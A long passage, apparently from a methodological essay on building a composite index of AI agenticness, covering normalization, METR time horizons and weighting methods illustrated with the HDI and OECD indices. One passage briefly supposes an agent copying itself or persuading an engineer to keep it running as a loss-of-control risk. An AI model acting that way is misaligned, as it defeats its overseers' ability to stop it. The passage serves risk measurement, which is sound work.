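The OECD Handbook applies several normalization methods to average years of schooling in 23 countries, which ranged from 7.1 in Singapore and Slovenia to 12 in the United States. Finland, at 10 years, ranked ninth and had a z-score of 0.26 and a min–max score of 0.59. If the United States had reported 20 years, Finland would still have ranked ninth, but its min–max score would have dropped to 0.22.

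Some builders sort values into percentile bands, which lose even more information than ranks do. In the Handbook's version, New Zealand gets 80 points for 11.7 years of schooling and Norway gets 100 for 11.9, while Finland (10 years) and Sweden (11.4 years) both get 60.

Other indices keep the distances between values but cap the outliers. The Environmental Sustainability Index sets values outside the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to those limits. This makes sense if an extreme value is probably an error, but among AI systems it is more likely to come from the newest frontier model, which is the one a regulator most wants to know about.

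Min–max can also exaggerate small differences. If every system scores between 96% and 98% on a test, min–max stretches that two-point range to cover the whole scale from 0 to 1.

Dividing each value by the leader's is another common method, but it works only for quantities with a true zero, such as time in minutes. The Handbook gives an example in which a country's composite of temperature and humidity rises slightly from one year to the next if temperature is measured in Celsius, but falls if it is measured in Fahrenheit. Agenticness levels have the same problem, because numbering them 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5 would change the ratios between them.

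### The HDI's goalposts

UNDP uses fixed goalposts. Its technical notes for the 2025 report give these values:

| Indicator | Lower goalpost | Upper goalpost |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 20 years | 85 years |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 |
| Average years of schooling | 0 | 15 |
| Gross national income per head | $100 | $75,000 |

UNDP has a reason for each value. It found no country with a life expectancy below 20 in the 20th century, and it considers 85 a realistic aspiration. Eighteen years of schooling corresponds to a master's degree in most countries, and 15 years was the highest average UNDP projected for 2025. It counts any income above $75,000 as $75,000 because it believes further income adds almost nothing to human development.

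For income, UNDP takes logarithms before applying the formula:

income score = (ln x − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

*A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) explains that builders often take the logarithm of income because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Without the logarithm, a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 would add 0.013 to the score, the same as a rise from $50,000 to $51,000. With it, the poorer country gains 0.105 and the richer one 0.003. Estonia's $41,653 scores 0.911, but would score 0.555 on a linear scale.

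Estonia also scores 0.915 for health and 0.878 for education on these goalposts, so the geometric mean of its three scores is 0.901. UNDP's published figure for this year is 0.904. Rounding in the newspaper's figures explains only part of the gap, so an input or a goalpost may have changed since the 2025 notes.

Goalposts also avoid scores of zero. Min–max always gives the lowest system a 0, but da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out that a geometric mean needs scores above zero. UNDP sets its lower goalposts below the values of actual countries, so no country gets a 0.

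In the first years of the Human Development Index, UNDP scaled each indicator between the lowest and highest values observed among countries. It replaced these with fixed goalposts in 1994, went back to observed maximums in 2010, and fixed the maximums again in 2014.

### How the scale can change the winner

Three invented systems show how much an index depends on the scaling method. P can complete 600-minute tasks and use 4 tools, Q can complete 60-minute tasks and use 8 tools, and R can complete 6-minute tasks and use 2 tools. Task length and number of tools have equal weight.

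With linear min–max scaling, P scores 1 for task length and Q scores (60 − 6) / (600 − 6) = 0.091. For tools, P scores (4 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.333 and Q scores 1. R scores 0 on both. P averages 0.667 and Q averages 0.545, so P ranks first.

Taking logarithms of task length reverses the ranking of P and Q. Q's tasks are ten times as long as R's, and P's are ten times as long as Q's, so R, Q and P now score 0, 0.5 and 1 on task length. P's average stays at 0.667, but Q's rises to 0.75.

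Adding S, which completes tasks of 6,000 minutes but uses only 2 tools, lowers P's score for task length on the linear scale from 1 to 0.099 and Q's from 0.091 to 0.009. Q then leads P overall by 0.505 to 0.216, although neither system has changed.

| Method | P | Q | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear min–max | 0.667 | 0.545 | P |
| Min–max, logarithm of task length | 0.667 | 0.750 | Q |
| Z-scores | 0.57 | 0.37 | P |
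| Average rank (1 is best) | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |
| Linear min–max, after adding S | 0.216 | 0.505 | Q |
| Min–max with logarithm, after adding S | 0.500 | 0.667 | Q |
| Z-scores, after adding S | −0.21 | 0.50 | Q |
| Average rank, after adding S | 2 | 2 | Tie |

The ranking of P and Q reverses because adding S changes how many minutes one tool offsets. Before S arrives, the full range of 6 tools counts for as much as the full range of 594 minutes, so one tool offsets 99 minutes. Q's four extra tools are then worth 396 minutes, which is less than P's lead of 540. After S arrives, one tool offsets 999 minutes, so Q's extra tools are worth 3,996 minutes, far more than P's lead. No one chose these rates, which follow from the systems that happened to be on the list.

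Taking logarithms doesn't solve this problem. If the newcomer had been a system with 6-minute tasks and 20 tools, P would have led Q by 0.556 to 0.417 even with the logarithm. Using ranks doesn't solve it either. A system with 100-minute tasks and 3 tools would come between P and Q on task length but not on tools, which would break the tie in P's favor.

With fixed goalposts, adding a system can't change the order of the others. Suppose the builder sets goalposts of 1 and 10,000 minutes for task length, on a logarithmic scale, and 0 and 10 for tools. Q then leads P by 0.622 to 0.547, whatever other systems are added. However, an upper goalpost of 20 tools would put P ahead by 0.447 to 0.422. Choosing the goalposts is therefore still a value judgment, but the builder makes it once and in public, and can defend it without referring to the systems on the market.

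### Re-centering scores every year

Another drawback of z-scores is that recalculating them every year hides changes in the overall average. For most of the WGI's history, its builders rescaled each dimension annually so that the average across countries was 0 and the standard deviation was 1. If governance had worsened everywhere by the same amount, no score would have moved. A country's score could also drop even though its courts had improved, if courts elsewhere had improved more.

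Kaufmann, Kraay and their colleagues defended holding the average constant by looking for worldwide trends in the underlying sources. They found little sign of any, so the choice probably did little harm. But they had to check the sources because the published scores could not have shown such a trend.

This defense would not work for AI systems, which are changing quickly. Suppose three products could complete tasks of 30, 60 and 120 minutes last year, and can complete tasks of 300, 600 and 1,200 minutes this year. Their z-scores are the same in both years, because multiplying every value by ten also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by ten. A rule that applied to any system more than one standard deviation above the average would cover only the third product in both years, even though the other two can now complete longer tasks than it could last year.

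To keep a general rise visible, the OECD Handbook suggests standardizing every year's scores with the mean and standard deviation of a base year. The weakest of the three products would then go from −1.1 to 6.1.

### What happens to a fast-growing indicator

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggested task length as a measure of goal complexity. The best-known data on task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. It is the time humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

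METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to each model. It then fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

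METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon does not show how long a model can run unsupervised. The time horizon would therefore be a poor indicator of autonomy, though a reasonable one of goal complexity in software work.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about 50 minutes and had been doubling roughly every seven months. OpenAI's o3 soon reached about 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out on November 20. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person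 about a work week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information.

If an index took its bounds from the lowest and highest values in the sample, o3's score would have fallen each time a better model appeared. The table below uses GPT-4's time horizon of 4 minutes as the lowest value and counts a work week as 40 hours. The time horizon estimates come from different versions of METR's task set, so the scores are approximate.

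| Longest time horizon in the sample | o3's score, linear min–max | o3's score, min–max with logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 110 minutes (o3) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| About 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| About 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.04 | 0.52 |

On the linear scale, GPT-4, o3 and Opus 4.5 now all score between 0 and 0.13, so the indicator barely distinguishes between systems other than the newest. The logarithmic scale separates them more clearly, but o3's score still falls by almost half even though the model hasn't changed.

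Fixed goalposts would have protected o3's score, but they would have needed replacing sooner than a careful builder had reason to expect. At the March 2025 doubling rate, an upper goalpost of eight hours would have lasted until early 2027, but Opus 4.6 passed it in February 2026. A goalpost of 40 hours would have seemed cautious in January 2026, when Cotra gave only about a 20% chance that the longest time horizon would exceed it by the end of the year. The best models had roughly reached it by November.

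With an eight-hour goalpost and scores capped at 1, Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra both score 1, although GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks more than three times as long. Without a cap, GPT-6 Astra scores about 5 on a linear scale, and task length overwhelms every other indicator. On a logarithmic scale it scores 1.26, so task length distorts the index much less.

### Whether the logarithm is the right scale

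A logarithmic scale gives equal credit for every doubling, which is also an assumption. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested it on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in the curve with a flexible function of it, the same for every system, and estimated the function's shape from the data. This function, which represents how difficult tasks of each length are for AI, is close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing task length from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

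To score goal complexity, a builder could use their curve instead of the logarithm, so that equal steps in the score mean equal steps in difficulty. A regulator may care more about how much work people hand over to a system. Someone who delegates half-hour tasks instead of three-minute ones hands over ten times as much work per task, however small the increase in difficulty for the model. I don't expect one scale to serve both purposes.

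The estimates are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With goalposts of 1 minute and 40 hours, this interval covers the top quarter of a logarithmic scale and almost all of a linear one. METR (2026) reported in a March research note that correcting a modeling mistake had lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

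*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide the time horizons by 2.3. If that factor were the same for every model, it would not affect a min–max score based on the sample's own minimum and maximum. With fixed goalposts of 1 minute and 40 hours on a logarithmic scale, it would shift every score by about 0.11. Fixed goalposts therefore make scores comparable over time only if the underlying measurements are also stable.

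### When to move the goalposts

A doubling time of 3.6 months amounts to a tenfold increase every year. At that rate, an upper goalpost set at ten times the current best value on a logarithmic scale would last about a year. A goalpost that lasted three years would have to be set at 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time human work, and nobody can time people on tasks that long. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its newer task set includes longer tasks, but a distant goalpost can't make up for a test that no longer distinguishes between the best systems.

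It makes more sense to review the goalposts once a year and to announce in advance what will trigger a change, such as a leading system scoring above 0.9 on an indicator. A rule like this would also make it harder for a company to lobby for a change that favors its own product.

When the goalposts change, the builder should recalculate every old score with the new goalposts. UNDP does something similar for the HDI, publishing a consistent series for past years and telling readers not to compare figures from different editions of its report. Recalculation requires the raw values, so the builder should publish those too.

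Moving a goalpost can also reorder systems. When the upper goalpost for tools went from 10 to 20 in the earlier example, each tool counted for half as much and P overtook Q. The builder can prevent this by doubling the weight on tools relative to task length, giving weights of two thirds and one third. P then scores 0.365 and Q 0.415, which restores the original order. An index that uses a geometric mean doesn't need this correction. Raising an upper goalpost multiplies every system's score on that indicator by the same factor, so the order stays the same unless a cap was affecting some of the scores.

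Legal thresholds need the same care. Suppose a rule applies to systems that score above 0.7 for task length, which is about 75 minutes on a logarithmic scale from 1 minute to 8 hours. If the index's builder raised the upper goalpost to 2,000 hours, 75 minutes would score 0.37, and a rule left at 0.7 would exempt many systems it used to cover. Lawmakers could avoid this by writing the threshold in minutes.

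Recalculating scores is not enough when the measurement itself changes. The second edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which compares countries, revised the framework, the survey instruments and the scoring method together. After such a revision, a country's score may change even if its policies haven't. The usual safeguard is to score some of the same systems with both the old and the new method. When METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 in January, it re-estimated models it had already measured, so readers could see how much of a difference came from the change in tasks.

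## Setting the weights

Once every indicator is on a common scale, the builder of an additive index multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results. A weight's only role in this formula is to help set how large a gain on one indicator offsets a given loss on another, although people usually read weights as a statement of how much each dimension matters. Suppose an index gives autonomy a weight of 0.4 and generality a weight of 0.2, and measures both on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels from 0 to 5. Gaining one level of autonomy then adds 0.4 points to a system's score, as does gaining two levels of generality.

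Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, a survey that *Econometric Reviews* published in 2013, derive the rate for a general class of indices. In the additive case it comes to

trade-off rate = (weight 1 / weight 2) × (slope 1 / slope 2)

The slope is how much the normalized score rises when the raw indicator rises by one unit. With fixed goalposts, it equals 1 divided by the distance between them, so moving a goalpost changes the trade-off rate, as it did for the number of tools in the earlier example.

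If the builder narrowed the autonomy goalposts to 3 and 4 and left the generality goalposts at 0 and 5, one level of autonomy would add 0.4 to the index and one level of generality only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. One level of autonomy would then offset ten levels of generality, more than the whole generality scale contains, even though the weights would still be 0.4 and 0.2.

This is why it is a mistake to ask people how important autonomy is. If they say that it is twice as important as generality, their answer supports weights of 0.4 and 0.2 under both sets of goalposts, even though the trade-off rate is 2 under one and 10 under the other. Some respondents may be thinking of the worst thing a fully autonomous system could do, and others of the difference between two products they have used. A better question names two amounts, such as how many levels of generality would make up for a drop in autonomy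 from 4 to 3. The OECD Handbook points out the same mismatch: builders tend to think of weights as importance, but additive and geometric formulas use them as trade-offs. (A weight also differs from an indicator's actual influence on the ranking, which depends on how the indicators vary together.)

### Weights from people's judgments

Decancq and Lugo sort weighting methods into those based on value judgments, those based on data, and hybrids of the two. If the weights come from value judgments, someone has to decide whose judgments count, and people who disagree will have their lives (or their products) scored by other people's values. A builder who uses data alone faces David Hume's objection that facts about how things are cannot establish how they ought to be.

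**Budget allocation.** Each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, and the builder averages the answers. The method is quick and easy to explain. According to the OECD Handbook, it works for up to 10 or 12 indicators, and with more the task becomes too demanding. The Handbook also advises choosing people who know the whole subject, such as biodiversity experts rather than ornithologists for a biodiversity index. For the broadest choices, such as how to weigh the economy against the environment, it regards ordinary voters as the experts.

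Experts sometimes agree closely. Decancq and Lugo cite a German exercise in which 400 experts from very different backgrounds gave consistent answers about air pollution indicators. But even then, the points express importance rather than trade-offs, because nobody has told the experts how much of one indicator they would be giving up for another. Averaging can also produce weights that no expert supports. If half the experts give autonomy 80 points and generality 20, and the other half do the reverse, the average is 50 points each.

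**The analytic hierarchy process.** Respondents compare two dimensions at a time, saying which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. One respondent's answers might look like this:

| | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Goal complexity | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Generality | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, scaled to sum to 1. With three dimensions, the geometric mean of each row gives the same result. The means are 2, 1.14 and 0.44, so the weights are 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12.

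These answers are slightly inconsistent. If autonomy is twice as important as goal complexity, and goal complexity is three times as important as generality, autonomy should be six times as important as generality, but the respondent said four. To measure the inconsistency, the builder takes the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which would be exactly 3 for perfectly consistent answers and is 3.018 here. Subtracting 3 and dividing by 2 (the number of dimensions minus one) gives 0.009. Dividing that by 0.58, the average result for matrices of this size filled in at random, gives an inconsistency ratio of 0.016. The usual limit is 0.1, although the OECD Handbook notes that people often cite 0.2. If the respondent had called generality twice as important as autonomy, the ratio would have been 0.63, and the builder would have needed to ask again.

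The number of comparisons grows quickly, from 6 for four dimensions to 45 for the ten axes of Chojecki's scale. The comparison scale can also make a consistent person look inconsistent, because it stops at 9. Someone who thinks autonomy is five times as important as goal complexity, and goal complexity five times as important as generality, should rate autonomy 25 times as important as generality. Entering 9 instead gives a consistency ratio of 0.101, just over the limit. Passing the test shows only that the answers about importance are consistent with each other, which a respondent can achieve without considering any trade-offs.

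**Conjoint analysis and discrete-choice surveys.** Respondents see complete descriptions of two or more options and rank them or choose between them. They never state a weight. The builder infers the weights by fitting a model to the choices, often of this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₁ × (difference in autonomy) + b₂ × (difference in generality)

Here p is the probability of choosing the first agent. Each weight is a coefficient divided by the sum of the coefficients. Suppose b₁ is 0.8 and b₂ is 0.4. If the first agent is one level higher on autonomy and two levels lower on generality than the second, the right-hand side is zero, so respondents choose each agent half the time.

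This method elicits the right quantity, because every choice involves giving something up. It also takes more work, because four dimensions with six levels each allow 1,296 agents and about 839,000 pairs. The builder must therefore select a few informative pairs and use the model to estimate the rest. The simple model also assumes that a strength can always make up for a weakness, which the OECD Handbook says may be undesirable in fields such as the environment.

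**Regression on an overall judgment.** Well-being researchers often ask people how satisfied they are with life as a whole, then estimate how much health, income and other dimensions contribute to the answer. Decancq and Lugo call the resulting weights hedonic. For an agenticness index, raters could give each system an overall score, and the builder could regress those scores on the systems' levels on each dimension. This takes many more systems than the four that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated. The weights are also imprecise when the dimensions are highly correlated, because their effects are hard to separate.

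### Weights from the data

**Benefit of the doubt.** This method gives every unit the weights that suit it best. For each system, a computer looks for weights that

- maximize w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ for that system,
- give no system on the list a score above 1, and
- include no negative weights.

Giving each unit the weights that maximize its score has political appeal, because a government that scores badly can't blame the weights. No other weights would have given it a higher score. But many units may tie at the top. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings, Waymo's car scores 1 with all the weight on autonomy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-3.5 each score 1 with all the weight on generality. Only AlphaGo scores lower, at 0.75. ChatGPT-3.5 ties with Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though Claude is rated the same on generality and higher on everything else.

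Builders can prevent such results by setting a minimum for each weight, but they must use their own judgment to choose it. The OECD Handbook lists other problems: the best set of weights may not be unique, scores based on different weights are hard to compare, and a unit that already scores 1 gets no credit for improving.

In an agenticness index, it is also unclear which weights would favor a company. A company advertising its agent would want a high score, while one facing a license requirement would want a low one. If Waymo faced a license requirement and could choose the weights, it would put all the weight on generality and score 2 out of 5, rather than the 4 it would get for autonomy.

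**Principal component analysis** finds the weighted sum of the indicators that captures as much of their variation as possible. The builder calculates the correlation between each pair of indicators, extracts the first principal component (or several) and turns the loadings into weights. A loading shows how closely an indicator follows the component.

Suppose autonomy and goal complexity have a correlation of 0.8, and generality has a correlation of 0.1 with each. The loadings on the first principal component are in the ratio 1 to 1 to 0.24, so scaling them to sum to 1 gives weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.11. Generality gets a low weight because it provides information that the other two don't, which is a poor reason to give it less weight in a formative index such as this one.

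The weights also depend on technical choices that few readers could assess. The OECD Handbook illustrates this with the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators for each country. University enrollment gets a weight of 0.16 if the statistician extracts the factors by principal components, but only 0.02 by maximum likelihood. New data can also change the weights, so scores from different years may not be comparable.

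**CRITIC.** *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores 158 tests of AI models and sets its weights with CRITIC, another data-driven method. The index combines how well a test separates models, how much room for improvement it leaves and how many capable models report results on it. CRITIC gives more weight to an indicator that varies a lot and has low correlations with the others. The resulting weights were 32.63%, 35.74% and 31.63%. Zhu and colleagues describe the weights as objective and present the method as a way to eliminate subjective bias.

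Unlike principal components, CRITIC gives more weight to indicators that correlate less with the others. It multiplies each indicator's standard deviation by the sum of (1 − correlation) over the other indicators. With the correlations from the example above and equal standard deviations, autonomy and goal complexity get 0.275 each and generality gets 0.45, about four times its weight under principal components. Neither method uses an opinion survey, but someone still has to choose between them. Zhu and colleagues also use their own judgment elsewhere in the index, for example in splitting the room-for-improvement score 80 to 20 between a test's current difficulty and its projected difficulty. Their final weights are so close to one third each that reporting the decimals implies more precision than the method provides.

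**Precision.** The Worldwide Governance Indicators give more weight to sources with smaller errors. The OECD Handbook sets out the general formula for models of this type:

weight of a source = (1/σ²) / (1 + sum of 1/σ² for all sources)

Here σ² is the variance of a source's error, and the 1 in the denominator is the assumed variance of the true level across countries. If three sources have error variances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the values of 1/σ² are 4, 2 and 1, and the weights are 4/8, 2/8 and 1/8. These add up to 7/8, and the remaining 1/8 goes to the average of all countries, which pulls the estimate toward that average. The estimate's error variance is 1/8, so the builder can publish a margin of error with it. However, countries that lack a source will have different weights from the others, which makes scores harder to compare.

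Weighting by reliability makes sense when combining several ratings of the same thing. If three people score a system's autonomy, the most reliable rater should count the most. The method is not suitable for weighing autonomy against generality, because how easily a dimension can be measured has no bearing on how much of another dimension it should offset. The OECD Handbook warns that giving more weight to better data favors whatever is readily available. In an agenticness index, the number of tools would probably gain weight at the expense of goal complexity.

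### How much the choice of method matters

The OECD Handbook calculates the Technology Achievement Index for 23 countries using five of these approaches. Factor analysis, in the third column, is closely related to principal component analysis.

| Country | Equal weights | Factor analysis | Benefit of the doubt | Budget allocation | Analytic hierarchy process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
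| Korea | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Singapore | 8 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Norway | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| Slovenia | 23 | 22 | 22 | 23 | 23 |

Finland comes first under every weighting method compared and Slovenia comes last or next to last, but Norway's rank ranges from 5th to 16th. Korea does well under the analytic hierarchy process because respondents gave 21% of the weight to technology exports and 25% to university enrollment, compared with 12.5% each under equal weights. The choice of weights therefore matters little for the top and bottom of the table, but it can affect whether Norway ranks ahead of the Netherlands.

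Weights can also determine who gets help. Decancq, Van Ootegem and Verhofstadt (2011), in *What if we voted on the weights of a multidimensional well-being index?*, surveyed 1,552 people in Flanders about nine dimensions of their lives and computed each person's well-being under nine sets of weights. The weight on education ranged from zero to one third. They classed anyone scoring below 60% of the median as worst-off. Under at least one set of weights, 13.7% of people were in this group, but only 1.2% were in it under all nine. So for most of the people a targeted policy might reach, eligibility would depend on the weights.

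The same survey asked people how important they considered each dimension, and Decancq and colleagues used the answers to simulate a vote on the weights. The more pairs of dimensions a set of weights ranked in the same order as a respondent did, the more that respondent was counted as supporting it. Average support ranged from 24% for equal weights to 40% for weights from a regression on people's reported opportunities in life.

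The low result for equal weights is weaker evidence against them than it appears, because they counted as matching a respondent's view only where the respondent had rated two dimensions exactly the same. Someone who gave health an 8 and friendships a 7 counted as fully opposed to equal weights on that pair, even though equal weights might have been closer to their view than a set that gave friendships zero weight. The finding that no set of weights matched people's views on even half of the pairs is more solid.

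### What users of the Better Life Index chose

In 2011 the OECD let users of its Better Life Index choose the weights instead of setting them itself. The index compares countries on 11 dimensions, including housing, income, health and work-life balance. Visitors to the website rate each dimension from 0 to 5, and the site ranks the countries using those ratings. The OECD's *What's the Better Life Index?* says that which country comes first is up to the user.

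*What matters the most to people?* (Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto, 2018) analyzed ratings shared by about 130,000 users. It converted each rating to a share of the user's total, so a user who gave health a 5 and the ten other dimensions a 4 put a weight of 5/45, or 11.1%, on health, compared with 9.1% under equal weights. In OECD countries, health had the highest average weight, followed by life satisfaction and education. Men put more weight on income than women did, and women put more on community and work-life balance.

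The differences between groups were small. In a regression on 27,242 responses from 2014, men gave income about 0.6 percentage points more weight than women did, and users over 55 gave work-life balance 1.2 points less than those under 25. Age, sex, region and conditions in the user's country together explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in weights, so nearly all of the disagreement was between people in the same groups. If the same is true of agenticness, publishing one average for developers and another for regulators would hide most of the disagreement.

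The users are not a representative sample. Only 41% were women, young adults were overrepresented, and the site could not detect repeat responses. Balestra and colleagues also acknowledge that users never face a trade-off and may not realize that the site treats their ratings as relative. A user who rates everything 5 gets the same ranking as one who rates everything 1. The data are good evidence that people disagree about importance, but weaker evidence of the trade-offs they would accept.

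This disagreement affects the ranking less than one might expect. Kasparian and Rolland (2012), in *OECD's "Better life index"*, tried more than 430 million random sets of weights on the 34 countries then in the index. Each of 16 countries could come first under some set of weights, but Canada, Australia or Sweden did so in 96% of the draws. For about half of the pairs of countries, no set of weights could reverse the order. The main reason is that many countries do consistently well or badly across the dimensions. Twelve of the 34 scored lower than some other country on all 11.

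In *Is the Grass Always Greener on the Other Side of the fence?*, Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2017) repeated the exercise with more than 100,000 real users' weights and found that the ranking correlated with one based on random weights. When they ranked countries using each country's own residents' weights, they found greater inequality between countries. They suggest this is because successful countries have policies that fit their citizens' priorities, but it could also be that people come to value what they already have. Balestra and colleagues found that, on most dimensions, users who were more satisfied with an aspect of their lives tended to give it more weight. The builder of an agenticness index should expect something similar from developers, whose views on what counts as agentic may depend on what their own products do well.

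### The case for equal weights

Most composite indices use equal weights, and so does Presgraves's agency scale. Each of n dimensions gets a weight of 1/n. Anyone can check this, and a builder who commits to it cannot adjust the weights to favor a particular system. Equal weighting also avoids false precision. If surveys and statistical methods disagree as much as they did over the Technology Achievement Index, a weight of 0.31 on autonomy is no better supported than 0.25, but looks as if it were. Decancq and Lugo quote Mayer and Jencks, who made a similar argument about ten kinds of hardship. They would have liked to weight each by its importance to legislators and the public, but had no reliable basis for doing so.

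Some evidence suggests that experts would choose roughly equal weights anyway. Chowdhury and Squire asked development researchers around the world to rate the components of the HDI from 0 to 10, and the average weights did not differ significantly from equal ones. Their article also describes equal weighting as "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong."

Equal weights still set trade-offs between dimensions. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, they imply that going from a single game to a set of closely related tasks makes up for losing the ability to work without input on critical decisions. A builder who chooses equal weights accepts that trade-off, even if they would hesitate to defend it in public. Critics of the HDI have raised the same objection to the value its weights place on a year of life.

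Equal weights also depend on how the builder divides up the subject. Autonomy would get 25% on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's list of four dimensions but 10% on Chojecki's list of ten. Within a single list, it matters whether the builder weights the indicators or the dimensions equally. If autonomy has three indicators and each of the other three dimensions has one, equal weights on the six indicators give autonomy half of the total. A builder could then increase autonomy's weight by adding another indicator for it.

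Equal weights on the dimensions are reasonable for a first agenticness index, mainly because they are easy to understand and criticize. The builder should state in words what trade-offs these weights imply, so that readers can judge whether the trade-offs make sense.

### Weights for a purpose

To do better than equal weights, the builder has to decide what the index is for. A question such as "which of these two agents is more agentic?" leaves respondents to supply their own purpose, and their answers will then differ for reasons that the survey can't detect. Two likely purposes are predicting loss of control, where a system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it, and assigning liability after a system has caused harm. The dimensions bear on them differently:

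| A higher level of | Predicting loss of control | Assigning liability |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Gives people fewer chances to notice a problem and step in | Leaves the user less control over the decision that caused the harm |
| Efficacy | Allows more damage before anyone can respond | Makes larger losses possible |
| Goal complexity | Makes it harder to tell from single steps what the system is trying to do | Matters little once the harm has happened |
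| Generality | Gives the system more ways around a barrier | Matters little if the harm came from one task |

Generality shows most clearly how the weights depend on the purpose of the index. A self-driving car can kill someone, but it has no skills that would help it copy itself to another computer or persuade an engineer to leave it running. An agent that can program, write and plan might have such skills, so an index for predicting loss of control should give generality a high weight. In a lawsuit over a crash, it matters who could have prevented the crash, which is a reason to give autonomy a high weight. Whether the car can also write software is irrelevant. People may still disagree about who should pay more when autonomy is high. For example, a customer who switched off the approval settings has a weaker claim against the developer than one who had no such choice.

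The two purposes also call for different evidence. Whether autonomy or generality contributes more to loss of control is a factual question, so incidents could eventually show that the experts' weights were wrong. No incident could refute liability weights in this way, because they express a view about who ought to bear a loss. An index built by experts can match later outcomes poorly, as the Global Health Security Index did. In October 2019 it scored 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics and ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman, 2020) compared this ranking with Covid-19 outcomes in June 2020. Only 20 of 178 countries were within 20 places of their position in the index, and its two top-ranked countries were among the worst hit, even though a large team of experts had spent two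 and a half years on the index. The pandemic was still in its early months, however, some countries counted deaths poorly, and the failure may have come from the choice of indicators as much as from the weights.

### An elicitation for agenticness

Whom to ask therefore depends on the index's purpose. For loss of control, the obvious choices are safety researchers and engineers who run agents and see how they fail. Developers know their systems best but have a stake in the result, so the index builder should report their answers separately. For liability, regulators and a representative sample of the public have a better claim to decide the weights, with lawyers and developers explaining the likely consequences.

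Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe*, kept groups apart when weighting the European Innovation Scoreboard. They obtained pairwise comparisons from experts in universities, industry and government, and they report how likely each country is to reach each rank rather than a single ranking.

The central question in an agenticness survey could compare two invented agents that have the same efficacy and goal complexity, both at level 3:

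| | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4: does all its tasks alone in certain circumstances | 2: masters a set of closely related tasks |
| Agent B | 3: does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | 4: covers most human cognitive domains |

For loss of control, survey respondents could choose which agent is more likely to cause serious harm that nobody stops in time. For liability, they could suppose that each agent has caused the same financial loss while carrying out a customer's instructions, and choose the case in which the developer should pay the larger share.

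Agent A is one level ahead on autonomy and two levels behind on generality. A respondent who chooses A values one level of autonomy more than two levels of generality, and one who chooses B values it less. One follow-up question narrows the range of possible weights by repeating the choice with B's generality raised to 5 if the respondent chose A, or lowered to 3 if they chose B.

| First choice | Second choice | Steps of generality that offset one step of autonomy |
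|---|---|---|
| A | A | More than 3 |
| A | B | Between 2 and 3 |
| B | A | Between 1 and 2 |
| B | B | Less than 1 |

The same person could reasonably choose B for loss of control and A for liability. B leads by 0.45 points with weights of 0.25 on autonomy and 0.35 on generality, while A leads by 0.2 points with weights of 0.4 on autonomy and 0.1 on generality.

Similar pairs would cover the other dimensions, and a few extra pairs would check the answers. One should include an agent that scores higher on every dimension, to identify respondents who have misread the task. Another should repeat the first comparison at lower levels, with autonomy at 2 for A and 1 for B. If many people change their choice, the trade-off rate isn't constant, and no set of weights in an additive index can represent their views.

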